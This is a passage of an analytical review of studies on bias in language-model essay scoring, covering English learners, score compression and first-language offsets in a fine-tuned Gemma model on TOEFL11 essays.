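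That kappa is much less impressive than it looks, because the same model's scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.55. The kappa was probably high because it pooled tasks with very different scales, from 0–3 to 0–60. If a model gave every essay a 2 on the short scale and a 40 on the long one, its scores would agree closely with the raters' scores across the whole pool, but they wouldn't distinguish good essays from bad ones on either task.

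Oketch and colleagues found little bias by age or between Asian and non-Asian writers, in either closed or open models. But everyone in that part of the study was an English learner taking a Cambridge exam, so the results can't show how the models score learners compared with native speakers.

*Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, a 2026 review of language models that score second-language work, found that researchers examined fairness less often than any other question. Nine studies compared subgroups, with a median of 34 people per group. With two groups of that size, a difference must reach almost half a standard deviation to be statistically significant, which is nearly five times the usual audit limit of 0.10 standard deviations. Four studies looked for bias in the scores themselves. Two found no significant difference, and two found that models scored less proficient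 learners either more harshly or more leniently than others.

### ChatGPT on unpublished essays

Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) used a much larger sample in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*. Most of them work at the Learning Agency, which helped create ASAP 2.0, a collection of about 24,000 argumentative essays by American middle and high school students. They asked ChatGPT, running the May 2024 model GPT-4o, to score about 5,200 more essays from 1 to 6. These essays were unpublished, so ChatGPT could not have seen their scores in training.

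Besides instructions, the prompt included a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that human raters had given that score. The researchers wanted to imitate a teacher using ChatGPT, but few teachers would know those percentages.

ChatGPT's average score was 3.10, and the gap between English learners and other students was 0.34 standard deviations. Burleigh and colleagues had decided in advance to treat only differences of at least 0.5 as meaningful, so they concluded that the gap was not meaningful. They report that the human scores led to the same conclusion.

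This is a weak test of added bias. By the usual convention, a "small" gap is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, so two small gaps can be quite different in size. The researchers also compared ChatGPT's average score with the raters' average for each group. The difference for English learners was statistically significant, but the researchers again dismissed it as small or negligible. By that standard, an engine's difference from human raters could be several times the 0.10 limit and still be dismissed as small.

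In a comment on the article, the assessment researcher Dylan Wiliam objected that the analysis assumes the human scorers are right. He pointed to recent studies in which language models followed the rubric more closely than human scorers did.

### When a model avoids high and low scores

Burleigh and colleagues were more worried about how ChatGPT used the scale. It gave more 3s and 4s than the human raters did, fewer 1s, 2s and 5s, and no 6s. The missing 6s barely affect the averages, because raters gave a 6 to only 0.61% of essays, or about 32 in a sample of this size. The bunching of scores toward the middle matters more, because it can shrink a score gap without making the scores fairer.

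Suppose four English learners and four other students write essays, and a model gives a 3 to every essay that deserves a 3 or lower and a 4 to all the others.

| Group | Deserved scores | Average | Model's scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English learners | 1, 2, 2, 5 | 2.50 | 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.25 |
| Other students | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4.50 | 3, 4, 4, 4 | 3.75 |

The gap falls from 2 points to half a point, but all four learners get the wrong score. The best writer among them loses a point, and the three who need help now look average. In standard deviations, the gap falls only from 1.2 to 1.0, because the model's scores are also much less spread out. An auditor who reports the gap only in points could mistake the smaller gap for an improvement.

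Bunching may also explain a racial difference in GPT-4o's scoring. According to The Hechinger Report, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had the model score 13,121 PERSUADE essays in 2024 without showing it any sample essays. Its average score was 2.8, compared with 3.7 for the raters, and it gave only three essays a 6, compared with the raters' 732. It scored Asian American students about 1.1 points lower than the raters did, and white, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower.

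The researchers did not know why. But human raters had given Asian American students the highest average, 4.3, so a model that rarely gives top scores would tend to lower their average the most. If GPT-4o had lowered every group's average by the same percentage, Asian American students would have averaged about 3.25, close to the 3.2 they received.

This result doesn't show whether the model is biased against English learners, because many Asian American students are native English speakers and many English learners are not Asian. Asian American students also tend to score high, while English learners tend to score low. A model that bunches scores toward the middle could therefore lower Asian American students' scores relative to other groups' and raise English learners' scores.

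### Does GPT-4o recognize learners?

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested whether GPT-4o's scoring errors differ when it correctly identifies a writer as a non-native speaker. They used 5,592 PERSUADE essays on six questions. In one session, GPT-4o classified the writer as a native or non-native speaker, and in a separate session it scored the essay using the rubric and three scored examples. They repeated each step five times with reworded prompts and combined the results.

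GPT-4o guessed whether the writer was a native speaker for at least 97% of the essays on each question, and 75% to 87% of those guesses were right. On five of the six questions, about 93% or more of the writers counted as native speakers, so calling everyone a native speaker would have been right more often. GPT-4o did better than that only on the distance learning question, where a quarter of the writers were non-native and it was right 86% of the time. Kwako and Ormerod's probe also did best on that question.

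PERSUADE records official English-learner status, so "native" here probably includes bilingual students and former learners. Some of the GPT-4o guesses counted as wrong may therefore have been right in the ordinary sense of "native".

GPT-4o scored far less accurately than a fine-tuned XLNet model. Across the same six questions, GPT-4o's kappa ranged from 0.46 to 0.61 and XLNet's from 0.78 to 0.88.

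The main analysis was a regression:

scoring error = a + b × (learner) + c × (correct guess) + d × (learner × correct guess)

"Learner" is 1 for non-native speakers, and "correct guess" is 1 if GPT-4o guessed the writer's background correctly. Across all six questions, a was 0.457, b was −0.084, c was −0.163 and d was 0.502, with a standard error of 0.074 for d. The expected error for a learner is 0.457 − 0.084, or 0.37 points, if GPT-4o did not identify them as a non-native speaker. If it did, the expected error is the sum of all four numbers, or 0.71 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's scoring error for non-native speakers increases when it recognizes them.

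But the guess can't have affected the score, because GPT-4o made it in a different session. A correct guess also means that a learner's essay looked non-native but a native speaker's looked native, so the table rearranges the published coefficients by what GPT-4o guessed. It counts the few "uncertain" answers as wrong guesses.

| Writer | GPT-4o's guess | Error, all six questions | Error, distance learning |
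|---|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | Native | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Native speaker | Non-native | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| Learner | Native | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Learner | Non-native | 0.71 | 0.93 |

In both groups, the error was larger for essays that looked non-native to GPT-4o. On the distance-learning question, the error was largest for native speakers whose essays looked non-native, and it was smaller for learners than for native speakers when GPT-4o had made the same guess about both. The combined figures show larger errors for learners partly because two-thirds of them answered that question, on which the errors were large for everyone. Results on the other questions were mixed. The coefficient d was positive and significant on three of the six questions, but negative and significant on one.

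The simplest reading is that GPT-4o scores a certain kind of writing differently from the raters, regardless of who wrote it, rather than penalizing students for being English learners. The difference can still hurt learners, because they produce more of that writing.

It is also unclear whether the disagreement hurts these writers. Some of the study's estimates are negative, so the errors must have a direction, but the paper does not explain whether a positive error means GPT-4o scored an essay too low or too high. Depending on the answer, GPT-4o was either harsh on writing that looked non-native or lenient, as a model that pulls weak essays toward the middle would be. Harshness is more likely given the ETS result, in which GPT-4o scored the same kind of PERSUADE essays well below the human raters.

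### Telling the model that the writer is a learner

To isolate the effect of the English-learner label, researchers have to keep the essay the same and change only what the model is told about the student. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) did this in *Marked Pedagogies*, for feedback rather than scores. They gave 600 eighth-grade PERSUADE essays to GPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023), GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) and Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024). Each model commented on every essay twice, once with no information about the student and once after being told that the student "has an English language learner designation."

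With the label, the comments contained more words such as "spelling," "verb" and "tense," and fewer such as "evidence," "argument" and "reasoning." The 20 words most typical of the learner condition rose from 4.9% to 8.7% of the feedback, not counting common words and words about the essay topic. The researchers chose those 20 words because they were more frequent in the same feedback, so the size of the increase is not very informative compared with the kind of words that increased.

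Some of the shift could be reasonable, since the prompt asked for feedback that would best address the student's needs. But the essays were the same, and a student who needed help with evidence would have received less of that help because of a label.

Experiments on scores have used other labels. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review, describes a study by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5, from November 2022, scored identical writing lower when the prompt mentioned a low-income background or an underperforming public school. *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, a summary of a March 2026 conference paper, reports that adding details such as race, gender and religion raised the scores from two newer models, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 (both from May 2024), by about 2 points out of 100.

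Neither experiment included English-learner status. A label that focuses a model on grammar could lower the score because the model detects more mistakes, or raise it because the model penalizes them less. Researchers could test this by adding Tan and colleagues' sentence to a scoring prompt.

### Are the models harsher on grammar?

English learners' essays differ from other students' most obviously in grammar and word choice, so it matters how severely a model scores these. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested this on ELLIPSE, a collection of 6,482 essays by English learners that raters had scored from 1 to 5 on each of six traits. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B, a model from July 2024 and the best of the five tested, when the prompt gave only the trait names and the scale.

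| Trait | Kappa with raters | Model minus human, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 0.57 | −0.12 |
| Syntax | 0.41 | −0.48 |
| Vocabulary | 0.28 | −0.55 |
| Phraseology | 0.25 | −0.74 |
| Grammar | 0.20 | −1.04 |
| Conventions | 0.22 | −1.05 |

The model agreed fairly well with the raters about how an essay held together, but scored grammar and conventions a full point lower than they did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, released in August 2025, scored even lower, averaging about 1.3 to 1.6 points below the raters across the six traits. They are the newest models tested in any of these studies.

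More detailed instructions helped in some cases. On the ASAP 2.0 essays, which get a single overall score, giving Llama 3.1 70B the full rubric reduced its underscoring from 0.39 points to 0.05. On ELLIPSE, the full rubric barely changed the model's grammar scores and lowered its phraseology scores.

Kucia and colleagues suggest that the raters knew the writers were English learners, but the prompt didn't include this information. Raters often adjust their expectations for learners, while a model with no information about the writer may judge the essay by a native speaker's standard. ELLIPSE contains no essays by other students, so it can't show whether this puts learners at a disadvantage. The model may score other students' essays just as harshly.

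A small experiment suggests that models grade some writers more harshly than others. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 20 short essays in standard academic English, then rewrote each one in three ways, trying to keep the content the same. One version had spelling and grammar errors, one was informal, and one had phrasing typical of non-native speakers, such as unusual prepositions and literal translations. They instructed the models to score only the content and not to penalize grammar, style or non-standard English.

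Both models still penalized them. On a 10-point scale, non-native phrasing lowered an essay's score by 1.35 points with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.90 with Qwen 2.5 72B, a model from September 2024. Ordinary spelling and grammar errors lowered scores by only 0.60 and 0.30, so a test that only adds spelling mistakes to essays would miss most of the penalty for non-native phrasing. The informal versions lost the most, 1.90 and 1.20 points. Answers to math and programming questions lost little or nothing in most cases.

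No human scored the rewritten essays, so the experiment does not show that the models were harsher than people would have been. The rewriting may also have made some arguments less clear. But the experiment is good evidence that telling a model to ignore language does not guarantee that it will.

Kucia and colleagues recommend a simple correction. A school would have people score a small sample of essays, measure how far the model's average score is from theirs, and add the difference to every score the model gives. For most traits in ELLIPSE, five essays were enough to detect that the model was too harsh, although measuring the difference precisely would take more essays.

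The correction works if the model scores everyone too low by the same amount. Suppose a fifth of a district's students are English learners, and a model scores their grammar 1 point too low and everyone else's 0.25 points too low. The average error is 0.4 points, so the district adds 0.4 to every score. The learners' scores are still 0.6 too low on average, the other students' are now 0.15 too high, and the gap between the groups is unchanged. Adding 1 point for learners and 0.25 for everyone else would correct both averages, but then a learner and another student who handed in the same essay would get different scores.

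## An open model on TOEFL essays from eleven first languages

Adding the same correction to every English learner's score would also miss differences among the learners. In one large test, a language model fine-tuned on TOEFL essays gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian languages whose essays human raters had put in the same band. If the model gave each group the same average score as the raters did, probably only about half of that difference would remain.

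### 480 essays for training and 12,100 for testing

Gayed (2026), in *AiAWE*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B, a Google model from 2025 that anyone can download. ETS supplied 480 TOEFL essays on two questions. The human scores were averages of two ratings and ran from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Gayed used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original model unchanged. After training on 120 of the essays, Gemma scored the other 360, agreeing with the human scores at a kappa of 0.828. Gayed then trained a final version on all 480.

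In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed ran this final version on TOEFL11, a public collection of 12,100 essays from 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 by speakers of each of eleven first languages. The essays answer eight questions that Gemma had not seen in training. Their original scores came only from humans, because ETS had not yet started using e-rater on the TOEFL.

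ETS researchers built the collection mainly to help others write programs that guess a writer's first language. They considered giving every language the same mix of good and bad essays, but decided against it because the groups really do differ in proficiency (Blanchard, Tetreault and colleagues, *TOEFL11*, 2013). That makes sense for guessing languages but makes the collection harder to use for a fairness audit.

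A bigger obstacle is that the public version leaves out the raters' actual scores. It reports only whether an essay scored low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5), so an essay that scored 2.5 can't be distinguished from one that scored 3.5.

Gayed converted Gemma's scores to the same bands. The converted scores matched the human band for 77.8% of the essays, with a kappa of 0.702, and accuracy hardly varied across the eight questions. Gemma was off by two bands on only 2 of the 12,100 essays, but even a program that called every essay medium would never make an error that large, and it would be right 54% of the time.

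### Different scores within the same band

Gayed next compared Gemma's half-point scores for essays in the same human band. Speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scored higher than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was 0.33 points for medium essays, 0.30 for high ones and 0.21 for low ones.

The last column of the table shows each language's offset, which is how many standard deviations Gemma's scores were above or below the average for all essays in the same human band. The average lengths combine the figures that Blanchard and colleagues give for each question.

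| First language | Low band | High band | Average words | Training essays | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.4% | 61.2% | 377 | 26 | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 2.6% | 58.4% | 385 | 13 | +0.29 |
| French | 5.7% | 41.8% | 355 | 23 | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 7.2% | 41.6% | 361 | 52 | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 8.2% | 35.8% | 351 | 9 | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 8.5% | 31.5% | 361 | 7 | −0.10 |
| Italian | 14.9% | 28.5% | 324 | 5 | −0.01 |
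| Chinese | 8.9% | 25.0% | 362 | 83 | −0.23 |
| Korean | 15.4% | 23.0% | 337 | 56 | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 26.9% | 18.1% | 310 | 30 | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 21.2% | 17.1% | 311 | 50 | −0.34 |

These differences matter most near the edge of a band. When human raters put a Japanese speaker's essay in the high band, Gemma agreed only 52% of the time and rated the rest medium. For German speakers, it agreed 86% of the time. The pattern reversed in the medium band, with 92% agreement for Japanese speakers and 64% for German speakers. Overall agreement barely shows these differences, because it was between 75.6% and 79.8% for every language.

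Kappa would be misleading here. It was lowest for German speakers, at 0.531, although Gemma scored their essays the most generously. Few of their essays were in the low band, so their scores had a narrow range, which lowers kappa.

Gemma's low scores for Chinese speakers aren't directly comparable with e-rater's higher scores for test takers from mainland China, because the e-rater studies compared group averages, while Gayed compared essays in the same band. Gemma could give Chinese speakers the same average as human raters did and still have a negative offset.

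### Did the training essays cause it?

Gemma might misjudge writers whose first languages were rare in its 480 training essays. Gayed tested this by correlating each language group's number of training essays with its offset. The correlation was −0.43 and not statistically significant, so languages with more training essays did not get higher scores. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote nearly the same number of training essays, but their offsets had opposite signs. Chinese speakers wrote the most, and their offset was still negative.

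A shortage of training essays is therefore an unlikely cause. Italian, Telugu and Turkish had the fewest essays, and their offsets were close to zero. But the correlation is imprecise because it is based on only eleven languages, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.82 to +0.23.

The number of essays also doesn't show what scores they received. If most of the Korean speakers' training essays had low scores because those writers were weaker, Gemma could learn to treat a harmless phrase common among Korean speakers as a sign of weak writing, and more essays like these would strengthen that association. To check, researchers would need to compare the training scores by language. They would also need to consider the vast amount of text used to train Gemma before Gayed trained it further, which the test does not cover.

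### Better essays inside a wide band

Gayed leaves two explanations open. Gemma may be detecting real differences in quality that the wide bands hide, or it may be responding to features of a writer's first language in ways that fall outside the TOEFL scoring guide.

Essays in the same band almost certainly differ in quality between language groups. Judging by their band shares, German speakers averaged close to 4 on the original scale. Their medium essays were therefore weak for the group, and many probably just missed the high band with a 3.5. Japanese speakers averaged close to 3, in the middle of the medium band, so more of their medium essays would have scored 2.5. A fair engine would therefore give the German speakers' medium essays a higher average score than the Japanese speakers'.

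As in any matched comparison, regression toward the mean adds to this effect. It pulls Gemma's scores toward each group's average, and would do so even if the public scores were exact.

Both effects should be largest for the groups with the best writers, and the table fits this prediction closely. Gayed does not report how well the two rankings agree, but it can be calculated from his published tables. If d is the difference between a language's rank by share of high-band essays and its rank by offset, the squares of d add up to 9 across the eleven languages:

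rank correlation = 1 − (6 × 9) / (11 × 120) = 0.96

Ranking the languages by their average band instead, so that low-band essays count too, gives 0.92.

Wide bands and regression toward the mean would both produce an offset within every band, with the languages in much the same order each time. This weakens Gayed's argument that overall differences in proficiency can't fully explain the offset because it persists within each band. It also weakens his inference of a systematic offset from the order of the languages, which was nearly the same in all three bands (rank correlations from 0.88 to 0.96).

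Other TOEFL data support the idea that the groups really differ in proficiency. ETS's *Test and Score Data Summary for TOEFL Internet-based and Paper-based Tests* gives average writing scores for everyone who took the internet-based test in 2008. German and Hindi speakers averaged 24 out of 30; French, Spanish and Telugu speakers 21; Chinese speakers 20; and Arabic speakers 18. ETS warns that these figures describe only the people who took the test, and do not show that some language groups are better at learning English than others.

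### Why this does not clear the model

A real bias could produce the same ranking. If Gemma penalized certain errors more heavily than the raters did, and weaker groups made more of those errors, those groups would lose the most points. A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the offsets, so it would be just as high if every offset were twice as large as it should be.

A rough calculation suggests that the offsets are too large. Human raters put 7% of the European-language essays in the low band, 49% in the medium band and 43% in the high band. For the East Asian-language essays, the shares were 15%, 63% and 22%. Bell curves that fit these shares have averages of about 3.6 and 3.1, a gap of 0.5 points. Within the medium band, the same curves have averages of 3.12 and 3.03, only about 0.1 apart.

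The calculation also needs to know how closely Gemma follows the human scores. In the earlier test on 360 essays, Gemma gave an average of 2.17 to essays that humans had scored 2, and 4.54 to those that humans had scored 5. Each human point was therefore worth about 0.8 points from Gemma. If Gemma reproduced the average of each group, the difference to expect in the medium band would be:

0.8 × difference within the band + (1 − 0.8) × gap between the groups = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18

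Gayed found 0.33. The same method predicts about 0.1 in the low band and 0.2 in the high band, where he found 0.21 and 0.30. The differences he found are larger than predicted in all three bands, so Gemma probably widened the gap between the two groups by about a tenth of a point.

This estimate depends on assumptions that nobody has checked. Real scores do not follow a bell curve exactly, and the figure of 0.8 comes from a version of Gemma trained on fewer essays and tested on other questions. Still, to account for all 0.33 points, each human point would have to be worth only about 0.4 points from Gemma, half the figure used here.

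Comparing languages with similar human scores avoids most of these assumptions. German and Hindi speakers had nearly the same share of essays in each band, but Gemma's offset was 0.26 standard deviations higher for German speakers. French and Spanish speakers were also closely matched, and the offset was 0.21 higher for French speakers. Italian speakers had a slightly lower average band than Chinese speakers, but the offset was 0.22 higher for Italian speakers. With 1,100 essays per language, the standard error of each difference is only about 0.04, so chance is very unlikely to explain these differences.

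Length does not explain these differences either. In all three pairs, the group that Gemma favored wrote shorter essays on average. If Gemma had simply rewarded length, as e-rater did, it would have favored the speakers of Hindi, Spanish and Chinese.

Something else in the writing must have set these groups apart. Gayed suggests rhetorical organization, sentence structure and typical errors, but did not test them. Some of these are part of writing quality, and raters with a finer scale might have rewarded them too. The contrast between French and Spanish also shows that "European" and "East Asian" only roughly describe the differences Gemma was responding to.

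### A second model that favored German speakers

Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) had already tested a different model on part of the same collection in *Enhancing GPT-based automated essay scoring*, which Gayed describes. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 2,640 essays by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish, then tested it on 220 more from each group. On average, the model scored all four groups higher than the human raters did. The gap was largest for German speakers, with a standardized mean difference of +0.29, nearly three times the usual limit for a subgroup.

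Matching can't have produced this result, because the standardized mean difference compares the averages of whole groups. A tendency to pull scores toward the middle can't have produced it either, because that would have lowered the average for German speakers, the strongest writers of the four groups.

But the way the model assigned bands could have contributed. If it reported the most probable band, as BERT did with science scores, it would tend to favor groups where high scores are common, such as the German speakers.

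The model rated all four low-band essays by German speakers in the test set as medium. Four essays are very weak evidence of bias, and a model has little chance to learn from essays this rare. In a companion study, *Comparing GPT-based approaches in automated writing evaluation* (2025), the same three researchers found that an uneven mix of scores made the models less accurate.

Gayed points out that two models from different companies, trained on different essays, both favored German speakers. That makes a quirk of one model a less likely explanation. But both studies used human scores from the same collection. If the original raters were a little harsh on German speakers, any accurate model trained on fairer scores would look lenient toward them. This would explain Gemma's result better than GPT-3.5's, because GPT-3.5 was trained on those raters' scores and should have learned to be harsh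 too.

### Scores that could settle the question

ETS could resolve much of this by releasing the half-point scores behind the bands. Researchers could then subtract the average human score from Gemma's average for each language, without matching. If Gemma's averages differed from the raters' by the same amount in every language, the offsets would come from wide bands and regression toward the mean. If the difference were larger for German speakers than for Hindi speakers, Gemma would be scoring the groups differently than the raters did. With both raters' separate scores, researchers could also correct for chance and compare essays of equal quality.

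A smaller version of this test may already be possible. ETS gave Gayed half-point scores for the 480 training essays, and he knows the writers' first languages. He did not analyze fairness in the earlier study. The 360 essays he held back for testing probably include about 80 by speakers of the four European languages and 140 by speakers of the three East Asian ones. Gemma's errors on these essays had a standard deviation of about 0.44 points, so the standard error of the difference in average error between the two groups would be about 0.06. The test would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 points, but it would not be precise enough to compare individual languages.

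Researchers could also use a public set of essays from the Cambridge First Certificate in English exam. Blanchard and colleagues note that it includes actual scores, marks every grammatical error and contains two essays by each of 1,244 people. Each writer's second essay would provide a baseline, and the marked errors could show whether Gemma penalizes some kinds of error more than human raters do. But the exam has its own tasks and scoring guide, so Gemma might score these essays less accurately for reasons unrelated to first language.

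None of these scores would show whether the original raters were fair. To test that, new raters would have to score a sample of the TOEFL11 essays without knowing the writer's first language, the original band or Gemma's score. If they gave German speakers' medium essays higher scores than Hindi speakers' medium essays, the gap in Gemma's scores would probably reflect a real difference in quality. If they scored the two groups equally, that would suggest bias in Gemma. Detecting a difference of 0.15 points would take about 250 essays per group, assuming that the new scores within the band had a standard deviation of 0.6.

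Even these ratings would not be completely blind, because experienced raters can sometimes guess a writer's first language from the errors. Editors could correct the most recognizable errors in half of the essays, and the raters and Gemma could score both versions. If the corrections raised Gemma's scores much more than the raters' scores, Gemma would be penalizing those errors too heavily.

New raters might also find faults in the collection. Gayed read the two essays, both by French speakers, that human raters put in the low band and Gemma put in the high band. They were fluent and well organized, but each broke off mid-sentence. The original raters may have seen something that the public text does not contain, or they may have been wrong.
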